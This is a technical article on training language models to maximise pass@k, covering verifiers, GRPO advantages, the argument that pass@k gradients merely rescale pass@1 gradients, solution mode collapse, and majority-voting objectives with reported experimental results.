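# Training language models on pass@k: new reasoning, or more weight on solutions the model already has

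## What pass@k measures and how a model is trained to raise it

Pass@k measures how well a language model solves problems when it gets k tries at each one. A program checks the k answers, and the problem counts as solved if at least one is correct. Researchers first used the measure to grade models that write computer code. Training usually aims to make each single answer correct, but in 2025 several groups began training models to make a set of answers more likely to include a correct one. The groups hoped this would lead models to try more varied solutions and so solve problems they couldn't solve before. Critics say it mostly makes models more likely to give solutions they could already produce.

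### One problem and its verifier

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by trial and reward, this distribution is called a policy. A sample is one complete response drawn from it.

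*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI described how it trained a model to reason, includes this problem: if a > 1, what is the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x? The answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. One way to get it is to square twice, which gives x⁴ − 2ax² − x + a² − a = 0, and factor that into two quadratics. Another is to set y = √(a + x), subtract the two equations x² = a − y and y² = a + x, and find that y = x + 1. A third is to treat the fourth-degree equation as a quadratic in a and solve for a. These are three different reasoning paths, but rewording one of them would not make a new path. There are also many ways to go wrong. For example, three of the four roots of the fourth-degree equation fail in the original equation, and a response that doesn't discard them before adding gets 0.

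A verifier is a program that marks a response 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Here it would compare the final formula with the reference answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models, named training on such marks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier training scored responses with a reward model, a second neural network fitted to human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier. For school arithmetic, the *Tulu 3* verifier extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the known answer.

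DeepSeek-AI did this with 16 samples for each of 32 questions at every training step, for 10,400 steps. The reward depended only on the final answer and on keeping to the required format, so a response that reached the right answer through an algebra mistake could receive the same reward as one with a correct derivation. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the average accuracy of a single answer rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

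### From marks to parameter changes

To turn the verifier's marks of 0 or 1 into parameter updates, training computes, for each response the model has written, the direction in which to move the parameters to make that response more likely. Multiplying each direction by its response's reward and averaging over many samples gives an estimate of the policy gradient, the direction that raises expected reward. In symbols, the gradient of p is the expectation of r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x, r(y) is the verifier's mark, and p is the chance that one sample is correct.

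In this plain form, a wrong sample contributes nothing because its multiplier is 0, and the estimate is noisy. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) describes the standard fix, which is to subtract from each reward the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. This reduces the noise without changing the expected direction. The difference is the sample's advantage, the number that multiplies its gradient. A positive advantage makes the sample more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

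Much of the work on pass@k training starts from one version of this recipe, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trained a second network of about the model's own size to predict the baseline. GRPO drops that network and compares each sample with its group:

- Draw n samples for the prompt and mark each one.
- Subtract the group's mean mark from each mark.
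- Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage.

Suppose 2 of 16 samples for the equation above are right. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each correct sample gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. (The full method also clips large changes in probability and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.) Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO in effect maximise 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p. Both are largest when p = 1, but they weight easy and hard prompts differently during training.

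If all 16 samples are wrong, or all 16 are right, every mark equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the verifier's marks on that problem at that step. A group of 16 contains no correct sample nearly 20% of the time when p = 0.1, and 92% of the time when p = 0.005.

The update acts directly only on responses the policy has sampled. But all responses depend on the same parameters, so making one good substitution more likely may also raise the probability of similar steps in unsampled responses, on this problem or others.

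### Pass@1 and pass@k

Let p be the chance that a model's answer to a prompt is correct in a single sample. Pass@1 is the average of p over the prompts in a test. The chance that k independent samples all fail is (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for one prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If a model answers a prompt correctly one time in ten (p = 0.1), its pass@8 on that prompt is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 0.57.

A test score also averages pass@k over prompts, so it depends on how success is spread across them. On a test of two problems, one model might have p = 0.5 on both, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but at k = 8 the first model scores 0.996 and the second still scores 0.5. A large gap between pass@1 and pass@k therefore suggests that there are problems the model solves only some of the time.

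Pass@k grew out of program synthesis, where running a program on test cases shows whether it works. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) translated pseudocode into C++ and measured the share of programs its system got right within a budget of trials. A budget of 100 trials raised success from 25.6% to 44.7%. The trials were not independent samples, because the system tried candidate programs in order from most to least probable.

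Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the definition of pass@k now in use, along with its estimator, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They credited the metric itself to Kulal and colleagues. They tested OpenAI's Codex on 164 hand-written Python problems, and it solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. For three example problems, they give single-sample success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 samples, the model is practically certain to solve each of the first two at least once, and its chance of solving the third rises to about 0.39.

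Nobody knows p exactly, so pass@k has to come from counts. Drawing k samples once and looking for a success gives a very noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample subsets that contain no correct sample. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give a short proof that the formula is right on average: any subset of k samples is itself a fair trial of pass@k, and averaging over all the subsets keeps the expected value and only reduces the noise. With 2 correct samples out of 16 and k = 8, the formula gives 0.77.

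Substituting the observed rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.66 in this example. This estimator is biased downwards because the curve flattens as p grows, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. Walder and Karkhanis show that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k.

### Why people began to train on it

One motive for training on pass@k was to match training to testing. Researchers were reporting pass@k on mathematics and coding tests while training models for single answers, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues asked whether one should "train what we test". They add that users often prompt a model several times and look for a response that works. This argument holds only where someone can recognise the correct answer. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples when an oracle that knows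 the tests picks it. A further tuned version of Codex solved 77.5% of problems when they used the tests to pick from 100 samples, but only 44.5% when they picked the sample with the highest average log-probability per token.

A second motive was that single-answer training did not seem to raise pass@k. *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning made the majority answer among K samples correct more often but did not improve pass@K. It described this as a sign that training had made correct responses more dependable without adding to the model's fundamental capabilities, and suggested that its choice of questions and simple sampling might be partly responsible. Walder and Karkhanis object that the usual methods draw many samples per problem but reward each separately, which favours the strength of individual samples over the usefulness of the set. They think this limits exploration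 and causes learning to stall on hard problems.

In the simplest version, k samples share one reward, which is 1 if any of them passes the verifier. The policy gradient multiplies each sample's gradient by that shared reward, so if only one of eight attempts at the equation succeeds, the seven failed ones are reinforced too. Averaged over many sets, correct samples are still reinforced more than incorrect ones, because a set that contains a correct sample always earns the reward. A risky attempt that fails doesn't lower the reward if another sample in the set passes, so rewarding one success in k tries might therefore be expected to broaden the search. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, describes this intuition and rejects it, arguing that for each prompt the gradient of pass@k is only a rescaled gradient of pass@1.

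### What a higher score can consist of

"Improvement" can mean three outcomes, which the fourth-degree equation can illustrate. Suppose that before training, the model solves the equation by factoring in 6% of samples and by substituting y = √(a + x) in 4%, so p = 0.1.

- Amplification: a known path becomes likelier. Factoring goes to 26%, the substitution stays at 4%, and p is 0.3.
- Redistribution: probability moves among several correct paths. Factoring might go to 10% and the substitution to nothing, with p still at 0.1.
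- Discovery: a problem on which nobody had observed a success becomes solvable.

Discovery also includes finding a new path on a problem the model already solves, for instance if the model began to solve the equation for *a*, which it had never done before. Amplification and redistribution do not count as discovery, however much they raise the score.

Pass@k can't distinguish amplification from redistribution, because for each prompt it depends only on p, the total probability of all correct paths. If a model takes one correct path 26% of the time and another 4% of the time, its pass@8 is 0.94. It would be the same if the probabilities were 30% and 0%, or 15% each. *LUMOS* (2026), a paper on tracing models' knowledge back to their training data, notes the same limit when it defines the metric.

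Pass@k can rise during training even as the model concentrates probability on fewer approaches. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, had a language model sort correct solutions by approach. Two solutions counted as different if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently, or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates in place of classical geometry. The language model's judgments agreed with human labels 85% of the time, slightly more than the human annotators agreed with each other. After GRPO training on Qwen2.5-3B, pass@1 rose from 15.2% to 27.8% and pass@32 from 60.3% to 64.4%, but the average number of distinct approaches among 16 correct samples fell from 2.30 to 1.79.

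Training can also improve a model's performance a great deal by shifting probability among strategies it already has. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do arithmetic with scrambled symbols, using worked solutions that ran forwards through the steps, backwards from the result, or a mixture of the two. They then ran GRPO on longer problems, rewarding single answers. Models that had seen only forward solutions levelled off at about 60%, and those that had seen only backward solutions at about 50%. Models that had seen both climbed above 95%, mainly because training matched each type of problem with the strategy that suited it. No new strategy appeared, but a model this small, working only with these symbols, may not have had much room to invent one. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much selecting among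 existing strategies can help than of the limits of training.

Discovery is hard to measure because a model may be able to solve a problem even when none of its sampled answers are correct. If the base model (the model before this training) has probability p = 0.005 of solving a problem in each sample, 200 samples will contain no correct answer about 37% of the time. A later success on that problem may be amplification of a solution the base model could already produce, so comparisons with the base model need many samples.

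When the reward goes to sets of k samples, does the policy learn to solve problems and find solution paths that it had practically no chance of hitting before, or does it put more weight on solutions it already had? If experiments disagree, is it because they differed in what they rewarded, how they drew samples, or how hard their problems were?

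## The argument that pass@k training adds no new direction of search

In November 2025 Yu, a researcher at Nanjing University, argued mathematically, without experiments, that rewarding sets of answers gives a model no new incentive to explore. The paper contains a short derivation comparing the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 on one prompt, and a theorem about a model that has found one way to solve a problem but not another. The derivation is sound, and other researchers had reached the same formula. The theorem supports the argument less than it first appears to.

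### The same gradient with a different weight

For one prompt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Changing the model's parameters changes this quantity only by changing p, so the chain rule gives

∇ pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p.

Here ∇p is the pass@1 gradient, and the number in front of it, the prompt weight, lies between 0 and k. Multiplying a gradient by a positive number changes only the length of the step, so on one prompt, pass@k training moves the parameters in the same direction as pass@1 training.

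Thrampoulidis and colleagues, who credit the formula to earlier work by Mahdavi and others, point out that (1 − p)^(k−1) is the chance that the other k − 1 samples all fail. One more correct sample raises the reward of the set only in that case, which is why the weight falls as the model improves. For k = 8 the figures are:

| p | Prompt weight | Chance that 8 samples are all wrong |
|---|---|---|
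| 0.01 | 7.5 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.0000008 | 0.000001% |

The weight equals 1 at p ≈ 0.26. At the same learning rate, a pass@8 step is longer than a pass@1 step on harder prompts and shorter on easier ones.

Yu finds a problem at both ends of the table. When p is close to 0, the weight is close to its maximum, but it multiplies an estimate of ∇p. That estimate is zero if all eight samples fail, which happens 96% of the time at p = 0.005. Yu concludes that pass@k supplies no signal where exploration matters most.

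That is true, but pass@1 training has the same gap, since it works from the same samples. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, argue more generally that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no version of policy gradient can make progress. The weight matters in the other 4% of cases, where a lone success at p = 0.005 counts 7.7 times as much under the exact pass@8 weight as under pass@1. Pass@k training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly once it has been sampled, but doesn't make the first one appear any sooner.

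At the other end, when the model nearly always succeeds, the weight is so small that the prompt practically drops out of training. Yu counts this as a defect too, because training then does little to improve the model further. Whether it is a defect depends on how people will use the model. At p = 0.9, someone who draws eight samples and can check them has almost nothing left to gain, since pass@8 is 0.99999999, but someone who takes a single answer still gets a wrong one 10% of the time.

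Many training methods differ from pass@1 only by a weight of this kind. Davis and Recht show that several standard algorithms all raise some increasing function of p on average, though they turn marks into advantages in different ways. The plain policy gradient raises p itself. Discarding the wrong samples and training on the average of the correct ones raises something close to log p. Davis and Recht note that the choice of function doesn't change the problem when there is a single question, because whatever raises one function raises the others. They say the practical effect of the choice is hard to predict when there are many questions.

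*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the gradient of log p is the sum, over every k from 1 upwards, of the pass@k gradient divided by k. For one prompt, this sum equals ∇p multiplied by 1/p, which is again a positive number.

### Two correct paths

Suppose a problem has two correct reasoning paths, and the model takes path A in 20% of samples and path B in 2%. The probability p that a sample is correct is then 0.22, and pass@8 is 0.86. Pass@k on one prompt depends only on p, so pass@8 would still be 0.86 if the model took A in 22% of samples and never took B.

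Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove the matching statement for pass@1. Any policy that puts all its probability on correct responses reaches the maximum reward, whether it always gives the same one or samples evenly from all of them. The same policies maximise pass@k, since pass@k is 1 exactly when the probability of a correct response is 1.

This indifference explains why nothing in the reward protects B, but it doesn't explain why B should lose ground. For that one has to follow the training itself, and the simplest model of it gives each path one adjustable score, called a logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities: path a has probability π_a = e^(z_a) / Σ e^(z_b), where z_a is its logit and the sum runs over all paths. If z_a rises slightly, π_a grows at the rate π_a(1 − π_a), and every other path b shrinks at the rate π_a π_b. Adding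 up these changes over the correct paths shows how p responds to each logit:

- for a correct path c, ∂p/∂z_c = π_c(1 − p);
- for a wrong path w, ∂p/∂z_w = −π_w p.

Gradient ascent on p therefore raises the logit of each correct path in proportion to the path's current probability. In the example, A's logit rises at a rate of 0.20 × 0.78 = 0.156 and B's at 0.0156. The difference between the two logits is log(π_A/π_B), so the ratio π_A/π_B, which starts at 10, keeps growing. Training on pass@8 multiplies both rates by the prompt weight, which is 1.4 at p = 0.22, so A's logit still rises ten times as fast as B's.

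Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this result for any rewards. They describe it as a feedback loop in which the more likely of two equally good outcomes receives the larger update, which makes it more likely still and its next update even larger.

The two-path example has an exact solution if one treats all wrong answers as a single third path and takes very small steps:

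| p | Path A | Path B | B's share of correct samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 9% |
| 0.50 | 0.474 | 0.026 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 0.883 | 0.017 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 0.984 | 0.006 | 0.6% |

The table is the same for pass@1 and for pass@k at any k. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) explains that multiplying the gradient by a positive function of p changes only the speed of training. The policy still passes through the same states in the same order. In this idealised setting, pass@1 training on one prompt would reach every distribution over paths that pass@k training can reach.

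It can take far longer to get there, however. At the same learning rate, pass@8 training needs nearly four times as long as pass@1 training to move from p = 0.22 to p = 0.5, and more than 100,000 times as long to move from 0.5 to 0.9. A pass@8 run of ordinary length would stall somewhere past the second row, with B's share at perhaps 5% and single-answer accuracy not much above one half. The falling weight that Yu criticises at high p is thus also a brake on concentration. (A higher learning rate would release the brake, but in a mixed training set it would also lengthen the steps on hard prompts.)

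Sinha and colleagues call collapse onto one outcome inevitable and describe the log-ratio as growing linearly. With a verifier that scores answers 0 or 1, the log-ratio of A to B keeps rising, but more and more slowly, because the factor 1 − p shrinks as training succeeds. B's share of the probability on correct paths falls from the start, but B's own probability rises before it falls, because at first both correct paths gain probability from wrong answers.

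Experiments on real models match the direction of this prediction. d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark of problems with several valid solutions, such as graph colourings and arithmetic puzzles, and used a program to identify which solution each response reached. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three objectives in five domains, and the chance that two correct responses to the same problem used different solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the Python domain, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

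One of the three objectives came from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. With the groups of 16 samples used here, its expected gradient is a blend of the pass@1 to pass@15 gradients. Diversity fell in all but one of the 15 comparisons across the three objectives and five domains, so it fell in at least four domains under this pass@k-based objective. The test covers one small model and puzzles with countable solutions, so it is unclear how far the result applies to long mathematical arguments.

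### What a small group leaves out

The calculation above uses exact gradients, in which B contributes at every step. Real training estimates the gradient from a group of samples, and eight samples miss B 85% of the time (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85). In those steps B contributes nothing to the estimate, while A still contributes if it is sampled. In the few steps where B is sampled, its contribution is comparatively large. Over many steps the estimates average out to the exact gradient, but a single run may be too short for that.

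Lochab and colleagues showed how much luck can matter in a toy setting where the policy starts with equal probability on three correct outputs. Exact gradients would keep the probabilities equal, but with sampled groups, GRPO amplified whichever output happened to come up more often until the policy concentrated on one of them arbitrarily. They add that a path whose probability is far below one over the group size gets practically no signal and can't recover.

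A group can also be large enough to produce an update and still too small to contain the rare path. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the probability of this. If a rare correct path has probability τ and the group has n samples, the chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers but not the rare path is

(1 − τ)^n − (p − τ)^n − (1 − p)^n.

For path B (τ = 0.02, p = 0.22), this probability is 31% with groups of 2, 71% with groups of 8, 52% with groups of 32 and 8% with groups of 128. Very small groups do little harm because they often contain only wrong answers, in which case the model doesn't change. Very large groups do little harm because they usually include B. Practical group sizes lie in between, where the probability is higher.

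Plyusov and colleagues simulated a softmax policy with 128,000 possible responses, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct response rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes most of the initially correct responses lost probability to a few others. Multiplying each update by 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the share of correct samples in the group, preserved more of them. This factor has the same form as the prompt weight for k = 2, so the simulation supports the idea that reducing a prompt's weight as its success rate rises slows the concentration of probability on a few responses.

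d'Aliberti and colleagues tested whether the missing samples were to blame. Enlarging the groups from 16 to 24 barely changed their measure of diversity, which was 0.004 with the smaller groups and 0.008 with the larger. They then stored one example of each correct solution that the model had found and kept training on all of them equally, so that a solution no longer had to turn up again to be reinforced. Diversity rose to 0.376 and pass@8 from 0.444 to 0.748. In other words, the model had been losing solutions that it was able to keep. The method only preserves what sampling has already found, as they acknowledge, and something else has to do the finding.

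Finite groups also complicate the claim that pass@k training differs from pass@1 training only in its weight. Because p is unknown, the weight must also be estimated from the samples. Thrampoulidis and colleagues estimate it for each sample from the others in its group. With 2 correct samples out of 16 and k = 8, the estimate of (1 − p)⁷ is 0.53 for a correct sample and 0.27 for a wrong one, although the exact weight would be the same for both. Each update contains this difference, although it disappears on average.

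Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, examined an estimator that gives weight to a correct sample only when no other sample in its set succeeds, and gives none to wrong samples. Its exact expectation still points along ∇p. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a version of GRPO that gave less weight to failures, the entropy (randomness) of the model's output collapsed faster. Two methods with the same expected direction can therefore concentrate the model's output at different rates in practice, and the one-prompt formula doesn't predict which will be faster.

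### Yu's theorem about two modes

Yu's second argument concerns a problem whose correct responses fall into two groups, or modes, such as paths A and B. The model has discovered the first mode and gives the second a probability below a small number ε. Yu's theorem is that the model will probably miss the second mode, that training will increase the probability of the first, and that pass@k will converge to pass@1.

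The first step bounds the chance of finding B. Each sample misses B with probability above 1 − ε, so k samples find it with probability below 1 − (1 − ε)^k, which is at most kε. With ε = 0.02 and k = 8, the bound is 0.16 and the actual chance is 0.15. The bound is correct, but it covers only one visit to the problem. If B's probability stayed at 0.02, ten visits with eight samples each would find it 80% of the time. B disappears for good only if its probability falls faster than training returns to the problem, and the proof doesn't compare those two rates.

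In the second step Yu takes an update rule that adds up the gradients of log π(y) over all the samples y in the batch, and assumes that a batch without B consists entirely of A. That doesn't follow in general. In the example, 78% of samples are neither A nor B but wrong. The assumption makes sense if the model has almost mastered A, or if training throws the wrong samples away. Granting it, the sum of the gradients is roughly the gradient of log π(A), which equals ∇π(A)/π(A). A small step of size η in that direction changes π(A) by about

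η · ‖∇π(A)‖² / π(A),

where the double bars denote the length of the gradient. A squared length can't be negative, so π(A) doesn't fall. The proof leaves open where A's extra probability comes from. It may come from B, or from wrong answers.

This update rule is not specific to pass@k, since it has no prompt weight and does not use failed samples. It describes a model that trains on its own successes, which is how most reinforcement learning of language models works, with pass@1 as the most common target. With the pass@8 weight inserted into Yu's rule, A still gains at every step, but by a sixteenth as much at p = 0.5 and by less than a millionth as much at p = 0.9. So late in training, the process the theorem describes is slower under pass@k than under pass@1.

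The last step compares pass@1 and pass@k once A dominates. If π(A) = 1 − δ and only A counts as correct, then pass@1 is 1 − δ, pass@k is 1 − δ^k, and the gap between them is δ − δ^k. As δ goes to 0, the gap closes because both scores approach 1. Yu calls this exploration collapse, but a model that divided the same total probability evenly among ten correct paths would show the same gap. On a single prompt, a small gap at high p indicates that the model is reliable but doesn't show how many correct paths remain.

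Yu links the result to experiments by Peng and colleagues, in which models that concentrated more had worse pass@k. The theorem can't explain that, because in it the probability of success, p, only rises, and pass@k on a single prompt can't fall while p rises. When pass@k falls on a test set, p must have fallen on some of the problems. Plyusov and colleagues found that pass@k can drop even on mazes with only one correct route each. Training can therefore narrow what a model solves without removing alternative solutions to the same problem.

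### The conditions of the argument

The gradient relation is exact under four conditions, and experiments may depart from any of them.

- **One prompt.** The weight differs from prompt to prompt, so the average gradient over a training set can point in a new direction. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, show that it can even conflict with the average pass@1 gradient. Having many prompts also gives a policy room to hedge between them.
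- **A mark of 0 or 1.** With partial scores, the natural counterpart of pass@k is the best score among k samples, and its gradient is not a multiple of the gradient of the average score. Suppose one approach always scores 0.5, while another scores 1 in 30% of samples and 0 in the rest. The first has the better average, 0.5 against 0.3. The second has the better expected best score out of eight, 0.94 against 0.5.
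- **Independent samples from one policy.** The expression 1 − (1 − p)^k holds only if all k attempts have the same chance of success and none affects another. If a separate policy makes each attempt, what one policy gains from a success depends on how often the others fail.
- **No transfer between prompts.** Through what it learns on other prompts, the model may become able to solve one on which every sample has failed, and the prompt weights influence which prompts it learns from.

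The two-path calculation depends on the further assumption that each path has its own logit, whereas the paths of a language model share parameters. d'Aliberti and colleagues also leave out the clipping and drift penalty of the full GRPO method.

### A diagnostic and not a target

Yu concludes that researchers should keep pass@k as a diagnostic and not train on it. A low pass@1 with a high pass@k shows that the model can reach correct solutions but gives them too little probability, which helps researchers decide how to train it. For training, Yu recommends methods that explicitly reward exploration, diversity or the usefulness of the samples as a set.

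The case for this advice is strongest on prompts the model never solves, because the prompt weight then multiplies a signal of zero. Only a different source of signal, or transfer from other prompts, can help there. Yu also objects that drawing k samples wastes computation once a model is reliable. This objection is weaker, because GRPO draws a group of samples for every prompt even when it trains on pass@1.

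Changing only the weight on each prompt's update can still matter when a model trains on thousands of prompts at once. Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with eight samples per prompt and changed only a factor that shrinks a prompt's update as the success rate of its samples rises. Average pass@256 on the mathematics tests rose from 64.1% to 70.3%, with no loss in pass@1.

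## Majority voting as a training target, compared with pass@k

In majority voting, a model answers the same question k times, and the most common answer becomes the final one. This works without a verifier as long as answers are short enough to compare, whereas pass@k is useful only if someone can pick out the correct sample. In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama models on both measures with a single method. The two targets favour different kinds of problem, and only pass@k training produced large gains.

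### What one sample adds to the set

The method works for any function f that scores a set of k samples. For pass@k, f is 1 if at least one sample is correct. For majority voting, f is 1 if the most common answer is correct, with ties broken at random. Multiplying every sample's gradient by f gives a correct but very noisy estimate, whose variance grows in proportion to k.

To reduce the noise, Tang and colleagues subtract from f the score that the set would have had without the sample in question. The advantage of sample i is then

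A_i = f(all k samples) − f(the other k − 1 samples).

This leave-one-out advantage is sample i's marginal contribution to the set. Subtracting a score that doesn't depend on sample i leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as in pass@1 training.

Under pass@k, a correct sample gets credit only when no other sample in its set is correct. If two of eight samples are correct, both get 0, because the set would still pass if either one were removed. A set of eight contains exactly one correct sample 39% of the time when each sample has a 1/8 chance of being correct, but only 7% of the time when that chance is 0.01 and 3% when it is 0.5. The training signal is therefore most frequent on problems the model solves about once in k tries.

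Under majority voting, only a vote that can change the winner counts. Take three samples and two possible answers:

- If all three agree, every advantage is 0.
- If two are correct, taking one of them away leaves a tie, which is worth 1/2 on average. Each correct sample gets +1/2 and the wrong one gets 0.
- If two are wrong, each wrong sample gets −1/2 and the correct one gets 0.

A lone correct answer thus earns the whole reward under pass@3 and nothing under majority voting.

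Tang and colleagues also tried a variant that subtracts the set's average advantage from each sample's advantage. With one success in four, the pass@4 advantages change from 1, 0, 0, 0 to 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, so training now makes failures less likely. This lowers the noise further but introduces a bias, because the expected gradient is now that of pass@3. Both versions require exactly k samples per prompt, a restriction that Walder and Karkhanis's estimator removes.

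### Which prompts each target favours

With three votes and two possible answers, the correct answer wins if it gets two or three votes. The probability of that is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³,

and its derivative, 6p(1 − p), is the prompt weight for majority voting. The weight for pass@3 is 3(1 − p)². Just as the pass@3 weight is three times the chance that the other two samples both fail, the majority weight is three times the chance that they disagree, 2p(1 − p).

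| p | Weight, majority of 3 | Weight, pass@3 | Majority correct | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 2.43 | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 97.2% | 99.9% |

Majority training gives the most weight to problems where the two answers are equally likely. At p = 0.9, it still strengthens the correct answer's lead, with 18 times the weight of pass@3 training. At p = 0.1, where pass@3 training gives the most weight of these three cases, majority training gives less than a quarter as much. One more correct sample rarely changes the result there, because the wrong answer usually wins the vote anyway.

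More votes make the contrast sharper. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, give the weight for N samples when the correct answer needs m votes to win:

N · C(N − 1, m − 1) · p^(m−1) · (1 − p)^(N−m).

With 15 votes and 8 needed to win, majority training gives a two-answer problem a weight of 3.1 if the model solves it half the time (p = 0.5), but only 0.0025 if the model solves it one time in ten (p = 0.1). At p = 0.1, the weight for pass@15 is 3.4.

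Most problems have more than two possible answers, so the correct one can win with less than half of the samples. Ousherovitch and Tewari point out that 35% is probably enough if the strongest rival has 10%. Training can also improve the vote by spreading the model's mistakes over more answers while p stays the same, which pass@1 doesn't reward. Suppose p = 0.3. If the other 70% of samples all give the same wrong answer, a majority of three is correct 22% of the time. If they divide evenly between two wrong answers, it is correct 29% of the time. Yu's argument that the pass@k gradient is only a rescaled pass@1 gradient therefore doesn't carry over to majority voting in general, though spreading out mistakes doesn't lead to new solutions.

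A model can reach the majority answer by more than one reasoning path. Factoring the fourth-degree equation and substituting y = √(a + x) lead to the same formula, so both add to the same vote. But majority voting does no more than pass@k to preserve the rarer path, and it slows learning much less at high p, which gives the more likely path more opportunity to displace the other.

### Gains over ordinary training

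Tang and colleagues first tested pass@k training on a toy problem with 100 possible actions, each with a fixed reward drawn from a normal distribution. A softmax policy took four samples per update. Ordinary training, which rewards each sample separately, raised the average reward fastest, but pass@4 training was much faster at raising the best reward among four samples. This result doesn't conflict with Yu's argument, which assumes rewards of 0 or 1, because the rewards here vary continuously.

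The differences were small on mathematics. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, with four samples per problem. On the training problems, pass@4 training scored slightly higher on pass@4, mostly at the harder levels, while ordinary training scored slightly higher on average accuracy. On the 5,000 test problems, ordinary training still did well at pass@4, but it fell behind pass@4 training with 16 and 64 samples, where its score declined as training went on.

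When k was raised from 2 to 8, pass@k training gained more for a given distance from the starting policy, but each step moved the policy less. Ordinary training could therefore still reach a given pass@k in fewer steps. This is expected when the weight on a prompt shrinks as the problem becomes easier.

The effect of the training target also depends on how hard the problems are for the model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 already scored about 90% on the MATH training problems, on both pass@4 and majority voting, and the choice of target made no clear difference. On HARP, a set of about 4,300 harder problems, pass@4 training did significantly better at pass@4, but Tang and colleagues measured this only on the problems they trained on.

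Training for majority voting gained less. With four votes on MATH, it did slightly better than ordinary training on the training problems and slightly worse on the test problems. The variant with the extra subtraction did slightly better on the test problems. Ousherovitch and Tewari instead multiplied GRPO's advantages by the majority weight and trained Mistral-7B on MATH. With 16 votes, accuracy was 19.2% after ordinary training, 23.0% after training for 4 votes and 20.9% after training for 8. The standard errors are nearly 2 points, and when tested with the number of votes it had trained for, each model gained only about half a point. One likely reason is that a more accurate single answer usually improves the vote too, so ordinary training already provides most of the improvement.

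Code generation gave much larger differences. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 12,000 programming problems from CodeContests, with k = 8 and a reward for passing all tests. The table gives percentages on the CodeContests test set after 6,400 updates:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.2 | 35.1 | 39.8 |
| Pass@8 | 20.6 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary, with PPO | 24.9 | 34.6 | 41.1 |
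| Pass@8 with extra subtraction, with PPO | 22.6 | 45.1 | 56.3 |

Pass@8 training raised pass@100 by 12 to 15 points and lowered single-answer accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Pass@100 also rose on the hard problems of TACO, another programming benchmark, to 18.0%, compared with 11.8% without PPO.

Pass@8 fell during ordinary training and rose during pass@8 training, so part of the gap consists of problems that ordinary training made the model less able to solve. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model discovered solutions it couldn't have produced before. Tang and colleagues found smaller differences with an 8-billion-parameter model. They suggest this is because pass@k training stops updating the model on problems it solves more than once per set, and the smaller model has fewer such problems. If so, much of the benefit comes from not training further on problems the model can already solve.

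### The majority answer as the reward

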